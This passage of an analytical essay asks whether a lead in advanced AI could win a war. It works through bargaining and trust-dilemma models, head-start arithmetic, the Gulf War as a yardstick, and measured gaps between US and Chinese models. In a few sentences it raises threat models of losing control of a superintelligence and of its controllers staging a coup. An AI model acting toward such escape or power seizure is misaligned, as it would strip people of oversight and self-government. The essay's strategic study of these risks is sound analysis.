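Fearon published a general theory of such wars in 1995, and Delaney applies it to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Today the state that is behind in AI has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost it 10. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it, so it would rather accept a peaceful deal that gives it half, worth 50. But once the leader has superintelligence, the weaker state's chance of winning falls to 5 percent, and fighting is worth 5 − 10 = −5 to it. The leader could then break the deal and keep everything. If the weaker state expects this, it does better to fight now, which is worth 40, than to wait and end up with nothing.

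Nuclear weapons change the result. If the losses from war are 80 instead of 10, fighting now is worth −30, which is worse than waiting and gaining nothing. This is probably the best reason to expect sabotage rather than open war, since sabotage risks smaller losses and is easier to deny. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to try sabotage, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

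A rival that sees the danger could also propose an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back from racing as long as the other does too. Its illustrative payoffs give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other side holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

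The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning the race alone. If that value were 9, each side would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it were more than 10, each side would race whatever the other did. *The Manhattan Trap* sets the value low on the grounds that a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning country. People who want the United States to win the race generally think it could manage these risks, and would set the value much higher. They therefore disagree with the paper more about how much winning is worth than about whether a rival would notice a race.

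### Whether a divided rival could supply the allies

Cortés and Clive both needed local allies, such as Tlaxcala and Mir Jafar. A great power has its own factions and discontented regions, so an invader with better AI might look for allies among them. Writing on AI comes closest to this idea in its discussions of spies and propaganda.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects saboteurs to use planted or blackmailed insiders, and it notes that many of the scientists on an American project would necessarily be Chinese nationals. Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda more effective, but mainly by dividing people further and making them trust nobody. He considers it fanciful that AGI could persuade a large majority of whatever its owner wanted. A government that nobody trusts may fight badly, but people who trust nobody are also unlikely to trust a foreign invader. An engineer who ruins a training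 run helps the other side, but far less than Tlaxcala helped Cortés.

IAPS treats both superpowers as unified actors for simplicity, and thinks this is somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the important AI decisions. *The Manhattan Trap* also warns more about divisions inside the leading country. The few people controlling a superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies could probably use it to overpower their own government too, so the state that won the race might be the first to face a coup.

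## How large and how long an AI lead would have to be

People who expect an AI lead to be decisive usually ask how far ahead the leader's weapons would be, while people who doubt it usually ask how long the leader would have before its rival caught up. In the colonial wars, the size of a lead largely determined how long it lasted. Research moved slowly, so an army with weapons thirty years ahead had about thirty years to use them, unless the other side could buy the same weapons, as Menelik did. Kitchener could spend most of two years building a railway towards Omdurman because the Khalifa was not going to get magazine rifles in the meantime.

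### The head-start calculation

Faster research would separate the size of a lead from its length. Let L be the leader's head start in years, and let a be the pace of military research compared with the past, so that a = 10 means ten years of old-style progress every year. Assume that the rival follows exactly the same path L years later. The gap between their weapons, in years of old-style progress, is then

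gap = a × L

but the leader is alone in having any particular weapon for only L years. The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast.

| Pace of research (a) | Head start (L) | Gap between weapons | Time alone with each weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the past) | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 2 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| 30 | 1 year | 30 years | 1 year |

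The first and last rows have the same gap, but in the last row the leader has one year instead of thirty to make a new weapon in quantity, train people to use it and win a war. Faster research widens the gap without giving the leader any more time.

The leader still has an advantage after L years, because by then it has newer weapons. But a weapon helps only once the army has enough of it. Suppose that equipping an army takes three years at the old pace and the war takes three months. None of the three AI cases gives the leader three years and three months, so the rival would start receiving each weapon before the leader had finished equipping its own forces with it. If AI also made production and training ten times faster, the leader would need between six and seven months in all, including the war. A lead of one or two years would then be long enough, and a lead of six months would be slightly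 too short. Fast production therefore matters at least as much as fast research to a leader that wants to act quickly.

The formula also holds only if the fast research lasts at least as long as the head start. If research ran at ten times the old pace for one year and then went back to normal, a two-year head start would be worth at most 11 years of progress instead of 20. Once the rival had finished its own fast year, the gap would shrink to two years.

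### Whether leaks and copying would stop

A real rival could copy the leader instead of waiting L years. Davidson wrote that a country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and in 2025 Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about how much copying would help.

Kokotajlo thought the spread would mostly stop by itself. Engineers who buy a new product need months or years to take it apart, understand it and make their own version. If the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal speed, the copy will be far out of date by the time it is finished. He also expected fewer leaks, because hardly any people will know the secrets once AI systems do the research. A foreign government can't place a human spy among the AIs. Hacking would also get harder if the side with better AI had better defences.

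Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with clues, such as the product itself. He also doubted that spies and hackers had ever spread much technology compared with companies that sell their products and publish their results.

It then turned out that they were imagining different situations. Davidson assumed that the copiers would have AI about as good as the leader's, and Kokotajlo assumed that they wouldn't. The head-start calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose copying a weapon used to take one year, and the rival's AI makes copying r times faster. The rival's copies are then a/r years out of date, in old-style progress. If the leader's research runs at 100 times the old pace, the results are:

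- With equally good AI (r = 100), the copies are one year out of date, just as they were before AI.
- With worse AI (r = 10), they are ten years out of date.
- With no help from AI (r = 1), they are a hundred years out of date.

Kokotajlo roughly estimated that AI from six months earlier might speed up research only a hundredth as much as the leader's AI, which would leave the rival in the last of these positions. He took this figure from AI 2027, a scenario he had helped write, which was itself guesswork. Davidson accepted that if AI improved that fast, a country relying on AI six months old probably couldn't copy quickly enough. But he expected software improvement to slow eventually. Other countries would then get AI nearly as good as the leader's, and they might still catch up if robots and factories had years of growth ahead.

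He also pointed out that the leader would need foreign companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or hire its suppliers. Davidson thought hacking would fail because much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on machines with no internet connection. He also thought working around the company would take many months, which a leader with a six-month head start doesn't have.

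Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might sabotage everyone else's AI projects, perhaps for years. Unlike faster research, sabotage would lengthen L itself. But the side that is behind can also use sabotage, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that it will. Kokotajlo's case is persuasive if the leader keeps its best AI to itself and refuses to sell what the AI invents. That would be costly, though, and AI companies have so far made most of their money by doing the opposite.

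### The Gulf War as a yardstick

These gaps mean little without knowing roughly how many years' lead wins a war. Kokotajlo suggested that over the last century, a lead of 20 years, or perhaps 40, would have let a country as small as Israel defeat one as large as the United States. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how a "20-30 year lead in military technology can be decisive". By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks.

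He lists the coalition's advantages, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, but he doesn't explain how he gets from these to 20 or 30 years. Probably no single number would fit. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, was only about a dozen years older than the American M1A1, but Iraq had nothing like a stealth bomber.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. If research ran at ten times the old pace, the leader could build up a lead of 20 or 30 years in two or three. He adds that a few months might be enough if AI improves very rapidly. But six months at ten times the old pace equals only five years of progress, far short of the 20 or 30 in his comparison. For a lead of months to be enough, research would have to be much faster than that, or the leader would have to win without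 new weapons. He suggests this could be done by hacking good enough to shut down an enemy's armed forces.

The Gulf War is also weaker evidence for the importance of technology than it looks. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, points out that the US Marines fought mainly with 1960s tanks that lacked the M1A1's thermal sights and armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the US Army. He argues that the coalition's losses were so low because its technology and skill combined with serious Iraqi mistakes.

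His main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment drove into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. One troop of 21 armoured vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi ones in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand stopped no shells and made the tanks easy to find on a flat desert. Their outposts also failed to warn them that the Americans were coming, so many crews were in air-raid shelters when the shooting began.

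The US Army and a research institute recreated the battle in a computer simulation, which let them rerun it with some of these conditions changed.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning (as in 1991) | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
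| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

American skill also mattered. When the simulated regiment kept all its technology but arrived strung out instead of in formation, it lost more than 25 vehicles.

This simulation covers one battle and explains the number of American deaths better than the outcome of the war. The coalition would very probably have driven even a more skilful Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but with much heavier losses. The simulation does show that a single number for the technology gap can't predict a result, because American losses ranged from 2 vehicles to almost 50 while each side's weapons stayed the same.

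The table also gives some support to Aschenbrenner. A single error was enough to ruin the Iraqi defence against the full set of American technology, and Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect the defence has to be. An army facing weapons fifty years ahead of its own might be unable to defend itself however skilfully it fought. Nobody has tested a gap that large between two skilled armies.

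The Gulf War also gives some idea of how long an AI lead would have to last. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the coalition took more than five months to gather its forces and about six weeks to win. It needed almost seven months in all, even though it already had its weapons in large numbers and wanted only to free a small country. Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years.

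### How far behind Chinese models are

Most available measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which people can use only through the company that made them. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

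Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete. The estimate depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models for tests they have seen.

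Governments have studied the AI gap mainly in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on these tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Models a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. In a joint British and American evaluation that same month, an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor, whose weights were released in November, matched an American model from June on three of AISI's simulated networks.

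The measured gap leaves out models that companies have not released, and a rival can distil only the models that the leader lets people use. Suppose an American company keeps each new model to itself for three months, and a Chinese company then needs three more months to distil it. The Chinese model will look three months behind but will really be six months behind. If the American company stopped releasing its best models, China would appear to catch up completely while the true gap grew. So the measured gap is a poor guide to what would happen if the leader became secretive, which is the situation Kokotajlo has in mind.

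### How fast AI research is speeding up

The second factor in the calculation is the pace of AI progress. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

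METR estimates that Anthropic's model improvement has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

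If military research also ran at twice its old pace, a four-month lead would be worth eight months of old-style progress. To be worth 20 years, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate for the Gulf War, it would need a far higher pace:

| Head start | Pace needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 times the old pace |
| 4 months | 60 times |
| 7 months | 34 times |
| 10 months | 24 times |

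Today's lead is therefore far too small by this yardstick. It could become large enough if research sped up enormously for both countries, or if it sped up only for the leader, so that the rival fell further behind every year. There is little sign of the second so far. Anthropic has been improving its models faster since late 2025, but in hacking, where there are figures for both years, the gap got shorter. Still, if everyone's progress doubles in speed and the gap stays at four months, the rival's models will be twice as far behind in what they can do.

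### From better models to better armies

None of these figures measures a gap between armed forces. An army can use only the models it has built into its equipment, and one side may be slower at this than the other. If American models are four months ahead, but the American military takes 18 months to put a new model into service and the Chinese military takes 12, then Chinese forces will be two months ahead in the models they use. For many jobs the difference wouldn't matter, because a drone that recognizes tanks reliably with last year's model, for example, gains little from this year's.

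The model gap can also understate the leader's advantage, if the leader has many more chips to run its models on.

Hacking is the closest thing to an exception, since the model does most of the hacking itself and nobody has to build a factory first. The government tests of hacking are therefore probably the best public evidence about a military gap, even though a model's score on a simulated network is a poor guide to how it would do against a well-defended real one. A four-month lead might be long enough to use in a cyberattack, but it is much too short to equip an army.
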